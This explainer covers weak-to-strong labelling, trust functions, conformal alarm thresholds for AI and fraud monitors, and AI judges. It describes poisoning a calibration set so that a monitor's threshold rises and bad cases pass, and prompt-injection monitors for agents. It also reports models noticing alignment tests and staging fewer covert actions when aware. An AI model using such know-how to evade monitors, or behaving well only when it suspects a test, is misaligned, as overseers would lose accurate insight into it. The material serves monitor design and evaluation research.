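A developer can often buy a few correct labels and has to decide how many. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) sets the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10. These prices are hypothetical, and what matters is their ratio. The labels they stand for, such as an expert's verdict on whether some code has a security hole, would cost far more.

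The teacher was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 8B, with eight billion. The student trained first on weak labels and then on correct labels for other examples. The budget also had to cover the labels used to decide when to stop each stage. The table shows the best mixture for each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks. The label counts are calculated from the reported mixtures, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

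| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | Weak labels | Correct labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 1,200 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | about 4,100 | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With very little money, *quantity* dominates. If $65 buys either 65 correct labels or 650 weak ones, the student learns more from the weak ones, because most of them are right and they are enough for it to learn roughly what the task is.

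In the *mixed* regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels that buying more would barely help. The remaining money is better spent on correct labels, but the budget is too small to train on those alone. With a budget of $257, about half goes to each kind.

Finally, *quality* dominates when the developer can afford enough correct labels to train the student fully. In the main illustration, which averages five tasks, this starts at a budget of about $1,024. The table still has 30% weak labels at $1,025, but they cost only about $42, or 4% of the budget, so it hardly differs from the illustration.

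The pattern was similar at other prices for weak labels. With a teacher eight times as large, the mixed regime became less pronounced, because the weak labels worked better on their own.

Putting two solved examples into the prompt during training raised accuracy on a $65 budget from 70% to 75%. It made little difference whether the answers in the prompt were right, but the quality of the training labels mattered a lot, so correct labels are better saved for training. Another refinement was to buy correct labels only for the examples where the student was least sure after the weak stage. On a $257 budget, this gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The resulting set of hard examples is also unrepresentative, so the developer can't reuse it directly to measure the student's overall error rate.

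Larger students needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but the same numbers brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since OpenAI's service may train models differently and the model had already received extra training that might help with exams. If the trend holds, today's much stronger models should need very few correct labels for tasks they already have the knowledge to do, but these results provide little evidence about tasks they have not mastered.

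The price of $0.10 also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correct labels, which at their price of $1 each would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. A developer who had those labels would do better to train the student on them directly, since about 4,100 were enough to reach 87%. In the experiment, the teacher stands in for some other cheap source, such as hurried annotators or a model that learned the task elsewhere. But a source that had never seen a correct label might make more systematic mistakes than this teacher, and the best mixture would then probably contain fewer weak labels. OpenAI's teachers had a similar advantage, since they had trained on correct labels for half of each dataset and, for chess, on 50,000 solved puzzles.

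None of these students came close to the reliability that a safety monitor might need. Mallen and Belrose note that their benchmarks are not accurate enough to test methods above 99%, and that correct labels could matter more or less above that level.

### Learning when the teacher is right

A developer can use correct labels to find out which of the teacher's labels to believe, rather than to train the student. An obvious way to choose is to keep the labels the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped only when the teacher's labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

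*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the teacher's internal activations, the numbers a language model computes for each piece of text as it writes. Earlier research had found that these can contain signs of whether an answer is right even when the answer itself doesn't. The method trains a small network, the trust function, to predict whether the teacher's answer is right from its activations at the end of that answer. The training data comes from questions with known answers. The developer then applies the trust function to the teacher's answers to new, unlabelled questions, keeps the highest-scoring answers, and trains the student on them.

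In the main test, the trust function learned from MMLU, which has about 100,000 labelled questions, and filtered answers to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The student trained on at most 2,000 answers from each. These are the average results for OLMo2-13B, a student with 13 billion parameters, whose one-billion-parameter teacher was right 43.1% of the time:

| What the student trained on | Accuracy |
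|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by a public reward model | 78.4% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The trust function gave the student nearly all the benefit of correct labels for these benchmarks without using any of those labels for training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure this benefit as *recovery*, which uses the untrained student as the baseline instead of the teacher. Training on the filtered labels gained the student 7.1 of a possible 7.4 points, a recovery of 96%. PGR would be misleading here because it would give the untrained student a score of (73.8 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 0.81, before it had learned anything from the teacher.

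Of eight students from two model families, one did significantly better with the filtered labels than with correct ones, two did significantly worse, and five showed no statistically significant difference. OLMo2-13B was one of the two that did worse, though the gap was small.

The gains were also uneven across benchmarks. Filtering raised OLMo2-13B's average accuracy by 6.2 points over unfiltered labels, and about four fifths of that gain came from OpenBookQA. Training on unfiltered labels reduced accuracy on that benchmark from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on filtered labels raised it to 78.8%. On the other four benchmarks, filtering added between 0.6 and 3 points.

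The trust function's reliability varied in the same way. For this teacher, its AUC at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.5 for guessing) was 1.00 on OpenBookQA and only 0.69 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. A perfect score is surprising for a teacher that answers a third of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly. The format of those questions may have given the answers away, which would be worth checking.

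### How many labels the filter needs

A hundred thousand labelled questions is not a small trusted set. To find out how many the method needs, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained trust functions on different numbers of chess puzzles and tested each on 1,000 others:

| Labelled puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

Even with only 100 labels, the trust function ranked answers much better than guessing would. But this test didn't measure how well a student would learn from the selected answers. A student needs the top-scoring answers to be mostly right, and an AUC of 0.76 doesn't guarantee that.

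The experiments also used correct labels elsewhere. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the experimenters kept as many answers as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. Counting these takes correct labels for questions that are supposed to have none. They did this to compare selection methods fairly, since every method kept the same number. For a developer who can't count the teacher's mistakes, they suggest using a small labelled sample of the new task to choose a cut-off. In chess, a cut-off chosen with 3,000 labelled puzzles kept 16% of the teacher's moves, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. The statistical guarantee behind the 10% figure holds only for a cut-off fixed in advance. After correcting for having tried 3,000 possible cut-offs, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15%.

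*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a related method that depends on whether the student knows the answer, rather than whether the teacher does. It trains the student to estimate this, then uses the student's own labels for questions it probably knows the answer to and smoothed versions of the weak labels for the rest.

### When correct labels exist only for other tasks

If people can't judge a task reliably, a developer may be unable to buy correct labels for it at any price, and may have only labels for easier or related tasks. This is a serious objection to the budget study, whose correct labels always came from the same task as the test. Mallen and Belrose leave training on easier tasks to future work, so their three regimes apply only where experts can still find the right answer, even if slowly.

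*Trust Functions* had more success with neighbouring tasks. Trust functions trained on the five multiple-choice benchmarks' own labels had an average AUC of 0.82. The one trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 with the same kind of teacher output, although it had seen no labels from those benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because MMLU has ten to a hundred times as many questions as most of the benchmarks. A large labelled set from a related task can therefore be more useful than a small one from the target task, at least when the questions have the same format.

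The method stopped working when the format changed. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognize correct chess moves from the teacher's activations, but this did not carry over to correct answers in general. A trust function that the company trained on short "fraud" or "harmless" labels would probably fail in the same way on long written investigations.

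Moving from easier to harder problems gave mixed results. In one test, the trust function was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems with plentiful labels, and then used to filter answers to the harder problems of Omni-MATH. The student was then tested on questions from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, could solve only 4.3% of these questions.

| Student | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
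|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

Both students improved considerably even with a very poor teacher, but most of the improvement came without the filter. The filter also selected few answers to hard problems. Of the 416 answers it rated highly trustworthy, 83% came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels, which made up only a quarter of the pool. About 80% of its choices at the easiest level were correct, compared with about 20% of its 51 choices at the two hardest. The students had to work out the hard problems from what they learned on easy ones, and the trust function could not reliably identify good labels for hard problems.

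Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only, with difficulty rated by how often people fail them. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or above, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

A classifier trained on labels from an easy task can also learn to detect something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. In some tests, they gave one solution, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to correctness,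 such as extra exclamation marks or a note that a character agreed with it.

They ran such tests on several methods, some trained on easy labels and some without labels. Performance fell when the added feature was more salient to the model than the truth, and no method was reliable. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped only sometimes. The results were similar when they mixed maths problems with political opinions. A good method would have been much less certain about the opinions, because they have no correct answer.

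Verified examples help only where the rival explanations give different answers, which is also true when choosing from a short list. Statements about numbers don't include a character who approves of them, so "pick the true one" and "pick the one the character likes" can fit them equally well. The developer would need at least a few correct labels for examples that contain the misleading feature, but may not know that the feature exists.

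### When the correct labels share the teacher's mistakes

Comparing the answers of several weak models can't reveal a mistake they all share. Suppose three models estimate a customer's loss from a fraud at $108, $110 and $112. The true loss may be $110, in which case all three are nearly right, or $100, in which case all three are about $10 too high. The estimates alone can't show which is true. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students that learn from several weak teachers. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal an error that all the teachers share, and two situations that look identical can require opposite choices of teacher.

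A few correct labels can resolve this. For the linear students covered by the theory, the expected loss from choosing the wrong mixture of *m* teachers is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of correct labels. The number needed therefore depends on the number of teachers, not the complexity of the student. But the labels have to cover the cases where the teachers are wrong. If every teacher mislabels a type of fraud that makes up 0.1% of messages, a random sample of 300 will probably contain no examples of it, just as it would probably miss rare poison.

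If the trusted labels contain the same mistake, they can't reveal it either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies students that learn from two biased sources. In general, no way of mixing the two leads to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

Suppose the company's older model labels every refund to a new bank account as fraud, and the investigators make the same mistake. These refunds are harmless and make up 4% of messages. In training with a budget for expensive labels, the student learns the mistake from the weak labels, and the investigators' labels then reinforce it. A trust function learns from the investigators' labels to treat the teacher as right about these refunds, so it gives the teacher's wrong labels high scores and passes them on to the student.

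Testing students against the investigators' labels makes this worse. A student that copies the mistake and is right about everything else scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 96%, while a student that is right about every message scores only 96%. The company will choose the worse student, and a PGR calculated from the same labels will also be higher for that student.

Neither the budget study nor *Trust Functions* tested for this, since both took the answers in their datasets as correct. But Burns and colleagues did show how much the pattern of a teacher's mistakes matters. When they replaced a teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student could often average them out and do much better than the labels it trained on. They also made the teacher's opinion trivial to copy by adding a sentence with its verdict to every question. Average PGR then fell from around 0.2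 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the method that lets students disagree.

They suspect that human mistakes will be closer to this second case. Models learn from so much human writing that a future model may be very good at predicting the mistakes a person would make. It would be less familiar with small models' mistakes, so the published results may look better than they should.

Mistakes that the teacher doesn't share are less dangerous. In chess, about 5% of the moves that the trust function kept were wrong according to the dataset's official solutions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked these moves with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, many were better than the official solution. Replacing them with the official moves made four students slightly worse. The accuracy of the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The trust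 function had also been trained on official solutions, but it apparently still accepted the teacher's good moves because the errors in those solutions didn't match the teacher's.

The company can therefore learn something by rechecking cases where the older model and the investigators disagree. To find mistakes they share, it needs evidence that neither produced, such as the bank's records of which refunds customers later disputed.

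## Setting a monitor's alarm threshold from a calibration set

The company's fraud model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the company has to set an alarm threshold before it can act on them. Developers who monitor AI agents have to do the same. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, explains that when a monitor detects worrying behaviour, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

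To find out how often the model gives harmless messages a score of 80 or more, the company has to score messages it knows to be harmless. A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud, and the model may score one harmless message in ten that high, or one in ten thousand.

A small error in the threshold can add many false alarms because harmless messages are so common. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A monitor that catches 90% of the phishing raises 450 correct alarms a day. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also raises about 500 false alarms a day, but if the rate is actually 1.5%, it raises about 750.

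### The conformal rule

Suppose the company scores 99 harmless messages and sets the threshold at the highest score. When a new harmless message arrives from the same source, each of the 100 messages is equally likely to have the highest score. The new message therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above the other 99, so the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

The general rule comes from conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, sort the scores of *n* harmless examples from lowest to highest and take the one at rank

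*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores above this one. A new harmless score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 possible places, so it lands above rank *k* with probability 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α. With 999 examples and a 1% target, *k* is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Tied scores can only reduce the number of false alarms, because a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger one.

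The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any monitor, good or bad. It requires the old and new harmless examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Training the monitor on the calibration examples would break this, since the monitor would probably give them lower scores than new messages.

With 98 examples, a new harmless message has the highest score with probability 1/99, slightly more than 1%. For a 1% target, the formula then sets the threshold at the 99th of 98 scores, which doesn't exist. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A target of α needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, or 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the same rule to certify AI systems' answers. One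 of its calibration sets had only 82 programming problems, so the strictest achievable target was 1/83, or 1.2%.

### What a single calibration set delivers

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. If none of its 99 harmless messages look odd, the threshold will be too low, and the monitor will raise too many false alarms until someone recalibrates it. With a 1% target, the true false-alarm rate is above 1% for 37% of possible sets of 99, and above 3% for 5% of them.

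Mouzouni considers a threshold set from 50 calibration examples with a target of 90% coverage, where coverage is the share of new cases at or below the threshold. Actual coverage falls below 85% for about 11% of calibration sets. With those sets, a monitor meant to have a 10% false alarm rate would have a rate above 15%. Testing the monitor on more data afterwards would reveal the higher rate but not lower it, because the threshold was already set from the 50 examples.

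The larger the calibration set, the less an unlucky sample raises the monitor's false-positive rate above the target. For a 1% target, the last column shows the false-positive rate that only one calibration set in 20 would lead the monitor to exceed.

| Harmless examples | Threshold | Rate exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 3.0% |
| 299 | Third-highest | 2.1% |
| 999 | Tenth-highest | 1.6% |
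| 9,999 | 100th-highest | 1.2% |

A company that wants a guarantee stronger than one that holds on average can use a stricter rule, which keeps the true rate at or below α for at least 95% of calibration sets. If the threshold is the highest of *n* scores, the true rate exceeds α with probability at most (1 − α)*ⁿ*. Setting this bound to 5% and solving for *n* gives the minimum number of examples, the same calculation as the rule of three.

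| Target false-positive rate | Examples needed for the average guarantee | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The company's 300 checked messages would be just enough for 1% with 95% confidence, but only if almost all of them were harmless.

### Testing the rule on email

Bista and colleagues tested the conformal rule in October 2026 on 39,935 emails from public collections. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 emails for testing. About half of the test emails were legitimate, and the rest were phishing or, more often, ordinary spam. Three models scored the emails. One was BERT, an older language model that they trained for the task. The other two were general chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), which they asked for a probability.

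For comparison, three ordinary methods were used to set thresholds on a separate validation set. One used the scores directly, and the other two first rescaled them, each with a different standard technique. The table compares the direct method with the conformal rule at a 1% target.

| Model | False positives, ordinary threshold | Unwanted email caught | False positives, conformal threshold | Unwanted email caught |
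|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The ordinary methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while the conformal rule missed by 0.5 points, always on the safe side.

Claude's fourfold overshoot is too large to be bad luck. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, when a 1% target allows 17. A likelier explanation is that Claude gave only 11 different scores to all the emails. If, for example, 0.8% of legitimate emails score above 85 and another 3.2% score exactly 85, the top 1% ends inside the block of emails tied at 85. Raising an alarm at 85 and above then gives a false-positive rate of 4%, while raising one only above 85 gives 0.8%. Rescaling the scores doesn't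 help, because tied emails stay tied. An ordinary rule that left out the whole tied block would probably have done as well as the conformal one. For BERT, which gave 1,176 different scores, the two methods hardly differed.

Coarse scores also explain why GPT-4o caught so little. The next threshold down would have produced too many false alarms, so the rule selected a much stricter one. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o as a monitor at this setting. When they let its answers vary and averaged three of them, it gave 105 different scores and caught 73% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

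They also recalibrated BERT with random subsets of the 2,000 emails. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% with 100, 500 or 1,000 emails, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000, so a threshold set from only 100 emails can easily miss the target. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 examples and having humans review every case until a team has collected that many.

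### Harmless examples from the wrong place

The guarantee weakened when the calibration emails came from a different collection than the test emails. After calibration on emails from Enron, an American energy company, BERT had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. The rate was 1.1% after calibration on SpamAssassin emails. When GPT-4o was calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, its rate was 1.7%, compared with 0.1% when both sets came from Enron. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

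If the two kinds of harmless email differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. A simple program could identify an email's collection from its text alone 97.7% of the time, so ε for the full text is large and the resulting bound is almost useless here. The distance between the two sets of scores may be much smaller, but measuring it requires known harmless examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can use them to recalibrate the threshold.

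A company's calibration set can differ from real use even when the messages in both come from the same source. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed harmless examples usually come from cases that a system cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed. If the company calibrates on messages that its older model cleared, it leaves out the harmless messages that looked suspicious, so the new threshold will probably be too low. Bista and colleagues suggest sampling so that the calibration set has the same mix of message types as real use.

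The threshold also applies only to the version of the monitor it was set for. After any change to the model or its prompt, Bista and colleagues would freeze the new version, collect fresh harmless examples and recalibrate before using it. A team that updates its monitor every month would therefore need 1,000 new verified examples each month.

### An audit of monitors for AI agents

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, October 2026) tested whether thresholds for agent monitors still worked on new tasks. The monitors used probes to read the agent's activations. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, worked through tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. After the agent had read the hidden instructions and before its next action, each monitor gave a score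 meant to predict whether the agent would obey them.

Gao fixed nearly everything before the test, including the part of the model that the probes read, the division of tasks between training, calibration and testing, the probes and the thresholds. Gao then ran the test once, on 119 cases with ten attempts at each, and kept the failed runs. These steps prevent a developer from trying many versions of a monitor and reporting the one that happened to fit the test.

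The calibration set had 100 cases with at least one safe attempt, in which the agent ignored the hidden instructions. Gao used the stricter rule with 95% confidence, which put the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% false-alarm target and the fifth-highest for 10%. A comparison monitor used only the visible text, including predictions by a larger model. In the test, 75 cases had a safe attempt that could cause a false alarm, and 38 had an unsafe attempt to catch.

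| What the monitor used | False alarms, 5% target | Caught | False alarms, 10% target | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last word-piece | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Both | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the whole text | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

With a target false alarm rate of 10%, three of the four monitors raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would have been less than 0.2%. The test used the same agent and kind of attack as the calibration set but different user tasks, which was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

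The monitor in the last row had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts, yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. This can happen because the threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring safe cases, while AUC depends on how the monitor ranks all the attempts. If those few safe cases score higher than nearly every unsafe attempt, the monitor catches almost nothing at that threshold, even if it ranks the other attempts well.

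These results don't show that activation monitors fail in general. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases and, with only 38, treats the evidence about them as insufficient. In two other settings, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, activation monitors stayed within both false-alarm targets and caught between 50% and 78% of the cases they were meant to detect, still below the 80% Gao had set as the standard for a usable monitor.

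### Counting tasks instead of steps

A monitor may score an agent many times during one task. If each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) in a task with ten such steps and 64% in a task with 20. If the chances aren't independent, the figure for ten steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task.

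The remedy is to decide what counts as one alarm and calibrate on that unit. If a person reviews whole tasks, the calibration set includes only the highest step score from each harmless task. The conformal rule then limits the share of harmless tasks that cause an alarm. But a thousand steps from 50 tasks provide only 50 examples, which is too few for a target false alarm rate of 1%.

In Gao's fourth setting, an agent worked in a web application for managing customers. The monitor scored 2,237 actions in the test runs, but the calibration set had only 23 independent task templates with harmless runs. The stricter rule requires 29 for a 10% target, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. With the average guarantee, 23 templates would have been enough even for a 5% target, so the monitor could have raised alarms.

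In AgentDojo, the unit was a case with ten attempts, and the highest-scoring safe attempt determined whether the case counted as a false alarm. This suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times. Gao also recalibrated the monitors for a single attempt per case. At the 10% target, the text monitor then raised 3 false alarms in 34 cases, or 9%, and caught 9 of 14 unsafe cases. The numbers are small, and Gao made this comparison after seeing the test results, but it suggests that a threshold chosen for one unit can't be used for another.

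The "harmless" examples in this test are also unusual, because in every one the agent had read hidden instructions and ignored them. An operator might want an alarm in those cases, and the false-alarm rate could be quite different on ordinary tasks without hidden instructions.

### One planted example

With 99 examples and a 1% false-alarm target, the highest score in the calibration set becomes the threshold. Suppose the highest score among the company's harmless messages is 62. A fraudster then gets one of their own messages, which scores 97, into the calibration set with the label "harmless". The threshold rises to 97, and every fraud that scores between 62 and 97 gets through.

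The threshold is the *j*th-highest score, where *j* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. An attacker who plants *j* examples with very high scores can set the threshold wherever they like. This takes about a fraction α of the set, or 10 examples out of 999 for a 1% target. Mouzouni proves the corresponding result for an AI system that can't answer some of the calibration questions. Each such question gets an infinite score, and the threshold becomes infinite once there are at least α(*n* + 1) of them.

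Planting fewer examples does proportionally less damage. If 5 of the 999 are planted, the threshold moves from the tenth-highest genuine score to the fifth-highest, and the expected false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. How much more fraud gets through depends on how many frauds score between those two thresholds.

Contamination can also be accidental, as when a company calibrates on ordinary traffic that it assumes is all harmless. If one message in 1,000 is an undetected fraud with a high score, a set of 99 has a 9% chance of containing at least one, which is enough to set the threshold. A set of 999 will contain one on average, but it would take ten to set the threshold, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. A larger sample from an untrusted source is more dangerous for the backdoor defences that a single bad image can ruin, but it is safer for a threshold with a fixed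 target, as long as the share of high-scoring frauds in the traffic stays well below α. Making the target stricter cancels this benefit, because with 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, a single score sets the threshold again.

Bista and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover poisoning of the calibration set. Poisoning that raises the threshold is hard to notice because it causes fewer false alarms, which the company might take as a sign of a better monitor. Lowering the threshold is much harder than raising it. To double the false-positive rate by planting examples with low scores, an attacker would have to supply about half the set.

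Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so checking them takes little work. With 999 examples and a 1% target, the company could reinvestigate the 20 or 30 highest-scoring ones and remove any that turn out to be fraud. It must keep harmless messages with strange scores, because the threshold has to allow for them. This check works only if investigators can recognise the bad examples, which professional annotators failed to do with the poisoned images.

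### What harmless examples can't show

The conformal rule uses no examples of fraud, so it can't limit how much fraud the monitor misses. A monitor that scored messages at random would still satisfy the guarantee. With a 1% target, it would raise an alarm on 1% of harmless messages and 1% of frauds. In the email experiment, BERT and GPT-4o both kept false positives below 1%, but BERT caught 99.5% of unwanted email, while GPT-4o caught 56.4%.

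Measuring a monitor's catch rate requires verified examples of the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Phishing emails are plentiful because people have collected them for years, but there are few verified examples of serious misconduct by AI agents. Even in Gao's test, which provoked the agent on purpose, the monitor caught 20 of 38 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 69% for the catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of cases, a developer would need it to catch all of 59 independent examples.

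Developers therefore supplement real examples with staged ones. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) passes cases from activation probes to AI reviewers and then to people. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The recorded incidents are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so they probably over-represent misconduct that is easy to detect. Developers can produce any number of simulated attacks, but these may not resemble what a model would do in real use.

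### Models that suspect a test

Staged misconduct is weaker evidence if the model realises that the situation is staged. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, or suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But if such thoughts are much rarer in real use, nearly all the staged examples differ from real ones in a way that the model has noticed.

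This suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

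*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes an earlier experiment that measured how awareness of being tested affected OpenAI models from 2025. When researchers removed this awareness from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If newer models react in the same way, staged tests will make misconduct look rarer than it is. The examples of misconduct they produce will also be skewed towards situations where the model didn't suspect a test or didn't care.

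This can mislead a developer about the monitor as well as the model. Suppose the harmless examples come from real work and all the misconduct comes from staged tests. A probe could separate the two by detecting whether the agent suspects a test, without learning anything about misconduct. The developer would correctly measure a low false-positive rate on real work and a high catch rate on staged misconduct, but the probe could still miss an agent that misbehaved during real work without suspecting a test. The probes that detected exclamation marks instead of correct answers failed for a similar reason.

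More realistic tests may reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated work as research assistants in an AI company. It also studied whether models can tell such scenarios from real use. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework, to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often with this tool than with Petri itself. It isn't clear whether this still holds for newer models.

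AISI checked the realism of its simulated runs by testing whether models could distinguish them from records of its own staff's real use of a coding agent. A developer can do a similar check on a monitor without any examples of real misconduct, by comparing its scores on harmless runs from staged tests and from real work, both of which are easy to collect. If the scores clearly differ, the monitor is reacting to the staging, and its catch rate on staged misconduct is a poor guide to its catch rate in real use. Similar scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the staged misconduct itself might still be unrealistic.

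## Correcting AI judges with a small set of human labels

An alarm threshold determines what happens to a single case, but developers also use AI models to measure rates, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose the company's fraud model now writes a short explanation of each alarm, and the company wants to know how many of the last 10,000 explanations are correct. The investigators can't read them all, so another language model, the judge, grades each one pass or fail, and it passes 80% of them.

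Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it is common to report this raw figure. But AI judges make mistakes, and having them grade more explanations doesn't correct for those mistakes. The investigators can grade a random 200 of the explanations themselves and use those grades to correct the 80% figure.

### Two corrections

The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct explanations that it passes. Its *specificity* is the share of wrong explanations that it fails. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.70. If θ is the true share of correct explanations, the judged rate *p* is

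*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the correct explanations that pass, and the second counts the wrong ones that slip through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.60, or 83.3%. As a check, if 8,333 of the 10,000 explanations are correct, the judge passes 7,500 of them. It also passes 500 of the 1,667 wrong ones, for a total of 8,000, or 80%.

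The raw figure was only 3.3 points off because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. If only half the explanations were correct, they would cancel out less, and the judge would pass 60%, which is 10 points too high. Raw grades therefore make models look more alike than they are. Two models with true rates of 50% and 83.3% would appear 20 points apart instead of 33.3.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is a measure of test quality called Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong explanations equally often. When *J* is 0, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's grades.

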